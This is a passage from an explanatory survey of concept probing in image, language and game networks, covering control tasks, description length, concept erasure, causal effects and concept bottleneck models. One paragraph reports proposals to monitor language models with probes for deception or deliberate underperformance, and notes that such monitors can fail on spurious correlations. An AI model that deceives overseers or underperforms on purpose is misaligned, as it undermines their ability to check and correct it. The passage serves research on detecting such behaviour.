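*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, uses a stricter control. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and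 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

The equivalent for images is to shuffle the "striped" labels within each class, for example among pictures of shirts. The control probe can still learn that shirts are striped more often than lemons, but not which shirts are striped. If the real probe does no better, its accuracy shows only that it can recognise classes.

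### How many bits the labels take

Selectivity depends on the design of the probe, such as whether its hidden layer has 10 or 1,000 units. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose two people have the activations for a set of pictures, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The stronger the pattern that links activations to labels, the shorter the message.

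In the *online code*, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block uses log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label takes few bits when the probe confidently predicts it and many when the probe confidently predicts a different one.

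Suppose there are 400 pictures, each striped or not. Without a probe, the labels cost 400 bits. The table compares a concept that a probe learns quickly with one that it learns slowly, assuming for simplicity that every true label in a block gets the same probability:

| Labels sent | Quickly learned: probability of the true label | Bits | Slowly learned: probability of the true label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
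| First 20 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.50 | 20 |
| Next 80 | 0.90 | 12 | 0.50 | 80 |
| Last 300 | 0.95 | 22 | 0.70 | 154 |
| **Total** | | **54** | | **254** |

Probes trained on all 400 pictures might be equally accurate for both concepts, but the description length would still show that one concept has a much clearer pattern in the activations.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large nonlinear probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the description length was shorter for the real labels (173 kilobits against 302). On this layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels with eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real labels with all ten.

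The measure also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another test on parts of speech, probes scored 97.8% on a trained layer and 95.7% on a random one, a small difference. Encoding the labels took 192 kilobits with the trained layer and 294 with the random one.

Description length would suit concept work on images, where researchers often have only a few dozen pictures per concept and want to know whether these are enough. It still requires a good probe dataset. If all the striped pictures show zebras, a probe can learn the labels quickly by recognising zebras, and the description length will be short even if the network does not represent stripes.

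### How powerful may a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang prefer probes that cannot memorise much. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite: always use the most accurate probe available. They treat probing as an estimate of *mutual information*, which is how much the activations Z reduce the uncertainty about a label T:

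I(T; Z) = H(T) − H(T | Z)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before the activations are known, and H(T | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average cross-entropy loss, in bits per label, can't be lower than H(T | Z), apart from chance variation in the test data. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the label, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

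Suppose, for example, that a concept is present when exactly one of two units is active. No weighted sum of the two activations separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a linear probe can't classify all four cases correctly, but a probe with one hidden layer can.

But Pimentel and colleagues also show that their definition undermines the purpose of probing. If a language model gives every sentence a different representation, the representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. A perfect probe would then reveal something about the language but nothing about the model. Similarly, a powerful enough classifier can detect stripes in an image's raw pixels, so finding information about stripes in a layer is little evidence of what the network has learned.

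Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues point to the same difficulty. They trained strong probes on BERT, another language model, and compared the results with those from word vectors that ignore context. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was zero or slightly negative. A negative gain is impossible in theory, because BERT's representation of a word in context also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this result to the limits of training on finite data. Even their estimates therefore depend on how easily a probe can learn, and they conclude that researchers should define ease of extraction more rigorously. Voita and Titov's description length is one attempt to do so.

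In practice, the disagreement is smaller than it seems. Pimentel and colleagues proposed their own control, which removes part of the information from the representation and measures how much the probe loses. According to Belinkov, later work found this control almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's, in theory and in experiments.

For an image classifier, the head is a natural standard for judging how easily a concept can be extracted. Where the head is linear, as after the averaging step in ResNet-50, it and a linear probe both compute linear functions of the activations. At an earlier layer, the head is nonlinear and could extract concepts that a linear probe would miss. A nonlinear probe is reasonable there if the investigator also reports a control or a description length.

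### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The most extensive use of concept probes on a convolutional network comes from *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021). AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its activations must have arisen from the game itself. Its network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 256 maps of 8 × 8, with one value for each square of the board.

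McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a piece is pinned. A program can compute all of these concepts from the board, so nobody had to label positions by hand. They trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. They repeated this for every concept and every block of the network at many stages of training, to show what it had learned, when and where.

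They used two controls. Probes on the raw board showed which concepts, such as the number of pieces, needed no computation. They also probed for random numbers to check that the method did not find patterns in arbitrary targets.

Many concepts became decodable at around 32,000 of the million training steps. From 64,000 steps on, a probe on the tenth block could predict more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. An opponent's threat of checkmate became easier to decode throughout the network, which suggests the network looks at least one move ahead. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, remained hard or impossible to decode.

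Other concepts, including threats, were easiest to decode in early blocks and much harder to decode in later ones. The network may have used and then discarded them, or encoded them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. An investigator who probed only the last block would have missed them.

A probe's errors may also show where a network's version of a concept differs from the human one. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe's estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and Black's queen could be captured in all 12. Stockfish's score does not need to account for an unfinished exchange of queens, because its search plays the exchange out.

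McGrath and colleagues stress that a probe may have found something that is only correlated with the concept. Their penalty on the probe's weights could also make it miss information. For example, if one map marks any queen that can be captured, a probe with few weights may cover only the squares where this happens most often.

A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched AlphaZero for concept directions without using human labels. Four leading grandmasters studied the resulting chess puzzles.

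### Traffic scenes and language models

Newer studies apply probes to models that combine vision with language. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models that answer questions about pictures. A driving simulator produced sets of pictures that were identical except for one concept, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way the pedestrian was walking, so a probe could not rely on differences in background or class. This design would also suit convolutional classifiers.

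A pedestrian's presence was almost perfectly decodable at 5 to 20 metres, but less so at 30 to 50. Walking direction was barely decodable when the researchers averaged the activations over the whole picture, but in some models it became partly decodable at 5 metres when they averaged the left and right halves separately. Averaging each activation map, as Alain and Bengio did for ResNet-50, can therefore hide a concept that depends on position.

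The models sometimes gave wrong answers about concepts that a probe could decode. When Theodoridis and colleagues asked which indicator was flashing on a truck 5 metres ahead, one model did little better than guessing, although a probe on its last layer was nearly perfect.

Researchers have proposed using probes to monitor language models for dangerous behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues explain that tests of a model's answers may miss deception or deliberate underperformance, which its activations might reveal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends checking such probes with control tasks.

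A probe doesn't have to meet as high a standard for monitoring a model as it does for explaining one. Sharkey and colleagues accept that a correlation may be good enough for monitoring if it still holds in the situations where people use the model. But models have so many activations that a probe can easily pick up a spurious correlation that fails on new data, so they recommend testing the probe on data that differ from its training set. Theodoridis and colleagues did this by applying probes trained on simulated scenes to real photographs. Depending on the model, the probes were right about whether a pedestrian was present in 82% to 98% of 168 photographs, and about the number of pedestrians in 62% to 90% of 52 photographs.

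## Does an accurate probe show that the concept is used?

An accurate probe for "horse" doesn't show that the classifier uses the concept. The probe may respond mainly to fields and fences, which often appear with horses. Or it may detect horses correctly from activations that the classifier's head doesn't use. Better example pictures can help with the first problem but not the second. To test whether the head uses the information about horses, an investigator has to change something and see what happens to the prediction.

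### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how accurate a probe can be without learning its concept. They studied a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 148 kinds of object from Broden. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then built a deliberately wrong one:

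1. Run the ordinary "horse" probe on more pictures that contain no horses.
2. Collect 50 pictures in which it wrongly detects a horse.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false alarms, labelled "horse", from other pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same new pictures, half of which contain horses.

They call the second probe's direction a *false-positive CAV*. Over the 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the false-positive probes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between each concept's two directions was 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often share a room, had a similarity of 0.44.

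Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a large part of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The 74% figure shows that accuracy alone can't establish what a probe detects. The similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence, because the second probe was trained on pictures that the ordinary probe got wrong. Some false alarms may also resemble the object rather than its usual surroundings. A cow has legs and a coat much like a horse's, so a probe trained on cows could do well on horses without relying on the pasture.

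Other evidence does suggest that the probes use an object's surroundings. Images generated to strongly activate the "car" direction showed vegetation and pieces of road as well as cars. Subtracting the part this direction shared with the false-positive CAV made the scenery much fainter. For "building", the probes often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

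### Measuring what a probe responds to

The same study proposes three measures to report alongside accuracy. *Hard accuracy* is the probe's accuracy after the researchers replace the background of each test picture with a random one. The *segmentation score* is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline. The table compares five kinds of probe:

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
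|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 |
| Ordinary classifier, equal weights at all positions | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.19 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.14 |
| Trained to match object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 |
| Trained to match outlines, equal weights at all positions | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.23 |

With random backgrounds, the ordinary classifier did little better than guessing. Its accuracy may have dropped partly because an object pasted onto a random scene doesn't look like a normal photograph. But the probes trained on outlines lost much less accuracy on the same pictures, so the ordinary probes must have relied more on the background. The difference of means had the lowest hard accuracy and did not improve with more examples, which fits its known weakness of including every difference between the two sets of pictures.

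The third measure, *augmentation robustness*, tests whether the probe's output stays the same under changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the picture or removing its colour. If such a change moves the activations by Δz, and v is the CAV scaled to length 1, the robustness is the average of

1 − |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

A score of 1 means the activations did not move along the CAV at all. Most scores in the study were above 0.95, but even a random direction would score about 0.997 in a layer with about 100,000 activations. The ordinary classifier scored 0.938 when the background changed, so its activations moved roughly 25 times as far along the CAV as they would along a random direction.

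Choosing the example pictures carefully can prevent some of these problems. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking both sets from a single class. For instance, to find the direction for a watermark, an investigator would compare pictures of dogs with and without the watermark, so that the probe can't use the features of dogs to separate the two sets.

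### Information a network does not need

Even a probe that detects exactly the right concept does not show that the network needs that concept. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task.

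They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one network design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the same design had been trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the networks with random vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Image classifiers often start from weights trained on ImageNet, so a probe may likewise find textures or objects that mattered only for ImageNet.

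Networks can also pick up useless information from the task's own data. In an artificial test, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks. They suggest that a probe's failure can therefore be more informative than its success. A network can't use a property that its activations don't contain, although a probe may also fail because it is too weak.

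A network may ignore information that would help it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a language model's last layer found the correct answer in 74% of the cases where the model had answered incorrectly. For reasons like this, *Understanding AI from the Inside* does not count probing alone as research into a network's mechanisms.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties from the activations of the language model BERT to see whether its predictions got worse. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts words.

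Removing any directions can harm a network, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
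| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes easily detected the start and end of phrases, but erasing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Erasing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that the word-prediction layer depends on it. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker, because erasing them removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random dimensions was almost as harmful.

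Erasure may also remove other properties that correlate with the target. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the network and retrained its last layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing those relations had removed more than intended.

A property that the last layer does not use may still have mattered earlier in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last. The result also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. Similarly, a zebra classifier could use stripes in a middle layer to identify the animal, and erasing information about stripes from the last layer would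 then change nothing.

### Erasing a concept in one step

Belrose and colleagues (2023) replaced this repeated training with a single formula in *LEACE*. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. Removing the difference between the average activations for pictures with and without stripes is therefore enough to hide "striped" from all linear probes.

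Many edits would achieve this. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It first *whitens* the activations, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions. It then removes the directions that correlate with the concept and reverses the whitening. For a concept that is either present or absent, the result is

r(z) = z − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

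Here μ is the average activation vector, Σ is the covariance matrix, and d is the difference of means. The fraction estimates how strongly the picture shows the concept, relative to the average picture. The edit moves the activations back along d by that amount.

In the earlier example, the two units are p = s + b and q = b, where s stands for stripes and b for brightness. If half the pictures are striped and brightness is unrelated to stripes, then d is (1, 0) and the fraction equals s − ½. LEACE subtracts this from p, leaving p = b + ½ and q = b, which removes the stripes and keeps the brightness intact. Deleting everything along d would have set p to a constant and destroyed its information about brightness as well.

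The formula uses both candidate directions for the CAV. It moves the activations along the difference of means, (1, 0), but measures the stripes along the classifier's normal, (1, −1), which cancels the brightness.

### Interpreting an erasure test

If LEACE erases stripes from a layer and the predictions stay the same, the network may still use stripes, because LEACE hides a concept only from linear classifiers. For example, suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two units is active, and all four combinations are equally common. Each unit's average activation is then the same with and without the concept, so LEACE changes nothing, but a later nonlinear layer can still detect the concept. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), a study of a network that classifies the products of particle collisions, therefore treats the loss of accuracy after erasure as a lower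 bound on how much the network relies on a concept when nonlinear layers follow. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar warning for image classifiers.

For deep networks, Belrose and colleagues propose *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE to every layer in turn. Erasure can also be incomplete in practice. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tested LEACE on language models. On scales where 1 is ideal, LEACE scored 0.64 for removing the concept and 0.83 for leaving other information intact. The researchers could not tell whether nonlinear encoding or spurious correlations caused the shortfall.

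A change in the prediction can also be misleading, because erasing one concept can partly erase another that the network uses. In the toy network from the first section, the head gives grass no weight. Suppose that half the pictures in the probe dataset show grass, and that 90% of these also show a horse-like shape, compared with 10% of the rest. The difference of means for grass then has a component of 0.8 along the horse unit. For a zebra on grass, erasing this direction lowers the horse unit from 1 to 0.6 and the zebra score from 7 to 6.2.

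Erasure also requires a sensible meaning for "absent". *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to concepts such as disease symptoms, which a person can normally lack. It leaves out gender and occupation because the texts do not describe a state such as "no occupation value". Even for stripes, the edited p equals b + ½, as if every picture were half striped, and the head may never have received such activations.

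*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) combines several safeguards into one test that would also suit image classifiers. It counts a property as used only if a probe can decode it and erasing it lowers performance significantly, and by more than removing a random set of directions does. Canizales and colleagues have already applied LEACE to image classifiers, including to erase many concepts at once.

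### Changing the picture

The concept can also be changed in the picture itself. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give the example of a dataset in which cars often appear next to bicycles. If editing out the cars leaves the "bicycle" score the same, the network does not use cars to recognise bicycles, however strong the correlation. They define the *causal concept effect* as

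CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where f(I) is the classifier's output for the image I. The notation do(C = 1) means that someone adds the concept and leaves everything else the same. This differs from selecting pictures that already contain the concept, because those pictures may differ in other ways too.

Goyal and colleagues tested the measure on pictures they could edit exactly. In one test, a network classified coloured bars as horizontal or vertical. In another, a network distinguished bathrooms from showers, and the researchers had pasted the same object into some of the pictures.

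| Task and concept | Frequency in the two classes | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, the network still ignored colour, but the TCAV score was 1.0. TCAV scores and effects are on different scales, so a score of 1.0 does not contradict an effect of 0.69. But a score of 1.0 for a concept with no effect would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of importance.

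Ordinary photographs are harder to edit. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to draw pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. In the room test with the strongest correlation, this gave an estimated effect of 0.65, close to the true 0.69. A version that started from real photographs gave only 0.35. The generator learns from data with the same correlations, so it may add a car when it is supposed to add a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that a random label has almost no estimated effect and that the class itself has a large one, though passing both checks doesn't prove the estimate right.

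When a clean edit is possible, it gives the most direct evidence that the network uses the concept. It requires no probe or choice of layer, and it works whether or not the network encodes the concept linearly. It doesn't show where in the network the concept has its effect, but erasure can help locate this.

### Does TCAV's derivative solve the problem?

Defenders of TCAV can reply that its score depends on the derivative of the class score along the CAV, not on the probe's accuracy. If the head doesn't use a concept, that derivative should be zero. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, describe this as the reason CAVs were introduced, although they go on to criticise CAVs.

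Gradients contain information that a probe's accuracy lacks. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 concepts while two language models trained. They measured how much of the training loss's gradient lay along each probe's directions, compared with random directions and with a control task. The probes usually became more accurate throughout training. For some concepts, such as part of speech, the gradient's alignment with the probe peaked early and then fell, and for others it rose again later. A concept can therefore remain easy to decode while the loss becomes less sensitive to it.

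But the derivative is only as good as the direction. Suppose a CAV mixes the intended concept c with a correlated concept e, so that v = αc + βe. The derivative is then

∇h · v = α(∇h · c) + β(∇h · e)

If the head does not use c, the first term is zero and the sign depends only on e. Even a very small β can then produce a TCAV score of 1, as with the slightly tilted CAV for grass. If the head uses both concepts, the derivative can have the wrong sign. Suppose α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, and c lowers the class score by 1 while the correlated concept e raises it by 3. The derivative is then −0.8 + 1.8 = 1, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that c raises the class score.

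A mixed CAV does not always give a misleading score. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moving along the CAV raised the class score of dog breeds about 70% of the time, while the rate for most other classes stayed near 50%, as it should. But several late layers, where probes are usually most accurate, showed no clear peak for dogs.

The derivative shows whether the head responds to the concept, but only if the CAV represents that concept and nothing else. Pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept, like those of Pahde and colleagues, would help to find such a CAV. Even then, the score would describe the effect of a tiny step along the CAV, not the effect of removing the concept, and it would vary with the choice of pictures, as Wenkmann and Garreau found.

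### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Rane and colleagues blame most of these errors on scoring one concept at a time. Their method, ICON, considers all the concepts together and asks how much of a layer's variance each one explains:

1. Label a set of pictures with every available concept and with the true class, and record the layer's activations.
2. Find the weighted mixture of labels and the weighted mixture of activations that vary together most strongly. Subtract what they capture and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1%. Statisticians call this technique *partial least squares*.
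3. For each mixture of activations, rank the labels by their weight in the matching mixture. Credit the first label with all the variance it explains, and each later one only with what it adds.
4. Sum these credits as shares of the layer's total variance. Whatever remains is the *unexplained share*.

Suppose a network analyses brain scans, and the patient's sex explains 30% of a layer's variance, income explains 12%, and the two together explain 32%. If sex has the larger weight, ICON attributes 30% to sex and 2% to income, and leaves 68% unexplained. Scoring each concept separately would attribute 12% to income, most of it due to income's correlation with sex.

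The data can't determine how to divide the 10% that sex and income share. Rane and colleagues chose to assign it all to the stronger label to reduce false alarms, but this can hide a weaker concept that the network uses. The true class is also one of the labels, so in a zebra classifier, ICON might assign "zebra" most of the variance it shares with "striped", even if the network recognises zebras by their stripes. ICON is therefore better suited to finding unwanted shortcuts than to explaining how a network recognises a class correctly.

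### The simulation against seven baselines

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on artificial images, where they could vary each concept in the program that drew the images and measure the effect on every layer. Only 15 of the 100 concepts influenced the images, but many of the other 85 correlated with one of those 15. They trained 90 networks and compared ICON with linear probes, two versions of TCAV and four standard statistical measures. The error below ranges from 0 (perfect agreement with the true shares) to 1 (complete disagreement).

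| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Final score | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON was clearly better in the two hidden layers, but at the final score the best method was *partial R²*, slightly ahead of ICON. Partial R² measures how much worse a regression on all the concepts becomes when one of them is left out. With about 5,000 pictures instead of 500, it also matched ICON in the second-to-last layer. ICON's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer labelled pictures to analyse layers with many activations.

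The comparison with probes and TCAV is less fair, because the true values in this test are shares of variance, which ICON reports, while probes and TCAV measure other things. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that part of the baselines' error comes from this difference in scale. A fairer comparison is how much each method's scores for irrelevant concepts changed as those concepts became more correlated with relevant ones. When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the linear probe's scores grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's hardly changed.

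The share of variance that a concept explains in a hidden layer also does not measure whether the model uses the concept. Concepts that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the prediction accounted for 72% to 84% of the true importance in the third-to-last layer, but only 1% to 2% at the final score. An investigator therefore has to follow a concept through the layers to see whether it is still important at the final score, where ICON had no advantage over partial R².

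### An artifact the network had never seen

The second test used photographs of skin lesions. Rane and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on pictures with no microscope lens in view, so it could not have learned to use a lens as a sign of melanoma. They then inserted a lens into a growing share of the melanoma pictures in the test set.

As the correlation between lens and melanoma in the test pictures rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the linear probe's score for the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. The lens's scores under both versions of TCAV were also substantial, but fluctuated. Its ICON score stayed below 1% in the last two layers. ICON did respond to a real shortcut, as the lens's share at the output rose from about 0% to 43% across networks trained with a lens in 0% to 90% of melanoma pictures.

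These results show that a probe's score can reflect correlations in the test pictures instead of anything the network learned. They don't quite establish that the correct score was zero, because an unfamiliar object can still shift a network's output by accident, and Rane and colleagues assumed that the lens did not. Since they had inserted the lens, they could have checked this by measuring the causal concept effect, which is the difference between the network's scores for the same photographs with and without the lens.

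### What ICON leaves unexplained

The percentages in the skin-lesion test are shares of the explained variance only. The 18 concepts and classes left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer of the two networks that Rane and colleagues examined in detail. At the output, the unexplained share was about 55% for the network trained without the lens and 42% for one trained with it in 40% of the melanoma pictures. A large unexplained share suggests that the vocabulary may be inadequate, which probes and TCAV don't reveal. But ICON can't determine whether the unexplained variance comes from concepts outside the vocabulary or from listed concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly, because, like a linear probe, it detects only linear relationships.

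ICON also observes the network without intervening on it, so Rane and colleagues recommend testing its findings in other ways. They did this for a network that detected binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the output mainly to the person's sex, while a probe also pointed to several health-related concepts. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex no longer correlated with drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%.

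## Can a classifier's decisions be written as rules over concepts?

An investigator can learn from brain scans that reveal a person's sex, or from pictures that show stripes, which concepts matter to a classifier, but not how the classifier combines them. Poeta and colleagues distinguish between expressing a concept's relation to a class as an importance score and expressing it as a logical rule, which can join several concepts. For the toy network in the first section, the rule "striped AND horse-shaped" covers every decision. For real classifiers, researchers either train a new classifier that has to predict the class from concept scores, or learn rules that imitate a classifier that is already trained.

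### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts, then predict the class from those concepts alone. They date from 2009 or earlier, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They resized one layer of a standard network to have one unit per concept and trained each unit to match its concept's label.

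In the notation f(x) = h(g(x)), the encoder g now outputs concept scores, and the head h turns these into class scores. There are three ways to train the two parts:

- In *independent* training, the encoder learns from the concept labels, and the head learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. The head receives predicted concepts only once the model is in use.
- In *sequential* training, the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's predictions.
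- In *joint* training, both learn together by minimising the class loss plus λ times the concept loss. With a very small λ, the model is close to an ordinary network.

Koh and colleagues tested these models on two tasks. In one, the models graded 36,369 knee X-rays for arthritis on a four-level scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the other, they identified 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs from the CUB dataset, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

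| Model | Typical error in X-ray grade (scale 0 to 3) | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy on the birds but not on the X-rays. On the X-rays, a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it.

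The bottleneck models also predicted the concepts better than linear probes on the ordinary network did, getting about 3% of bird attributes wrong compared with 9% for the probes. Koh and colleagues conclude that someone who knows the relevant concepts in advance should train with them instead of hoping to find them in the network later. The bird data are a weaker test of this because the researchers gave every bird of a species the same labels. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as black-winged. A network can therefore get the attributes right by recognising the species, just as a probe for "striped" can succeed by recognising zebras. The X-ray labels are a better test because they describe each picture separately, and the bottleneck models had a lower error there too (0.53, compared with 0.68 for the probes).

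### Correcting a concept by hand

If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the X-ray, she can change that concept's score, and the head will compute a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their true labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. These results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

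The effect of the corrections depended on the training scheme. With all the concepts corrected, the independent model did best, since its head had learned from true labels. A joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01 became slightly worse. This is hard to explain if its scores measure the concepts they are named after, because correct information about bone spurs should not make the grade less accurate.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether a bottleneck protects against spurious correlations. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the joint and independent models each misidentified 48%. Several species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against several backgrounds during training, which made the models less likely to associate it with one.

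### How concept scores leak the class

A concept score is usually a number rather than a yes or no. Suppose a bottleneck has only one concept, "striped", and the model has to tell zebras from tigers. The true concept label doesn't help, since both animals are striped. But if the encoder gives zebras a score of 0.95 and tigers 0.75, the head can separate them perfectly with a threshold of 0.85. Both scores are above 0.5, so the model also appears to predict the concept perfectly. This is called *leakage* because the scores carry information about the class that the concepts do not contain.

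Leakage makes rules read from the scores unreliable. Someone who rounds the scores to yes or no would conclude that the model labels striped animals "zebra", which is wrong for every tiger. Leakage also makes corrections fail, because a user who raises a tiger's stripe score from 0.75 to 1, since the tiger plainly has stripes, changes the model's answer to "zebra".

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of leakage in the X-ray task. They trained models with one concept at a time and compared them with a predictor that received the true label of that concept. The predictor's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Joint models could predict the grade well whichever concept they had,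 so their single score must have carried much more information than that concept. The sequential and independent models had errors close to the predictor's.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used heat maps to see where the concept scores came from. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker because Clark and colleagues showed that such maps can poorly reflect what a network has learned, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that current heat maps are unsuited to the task.

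Concept scores can also carry extra information without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always absent and their true labels could give no better than 50% accuracy. The model still reached 69%. Its score for "four" depended on how close a digit came to the boundary for fours, which gave the head information about the digit's shape.

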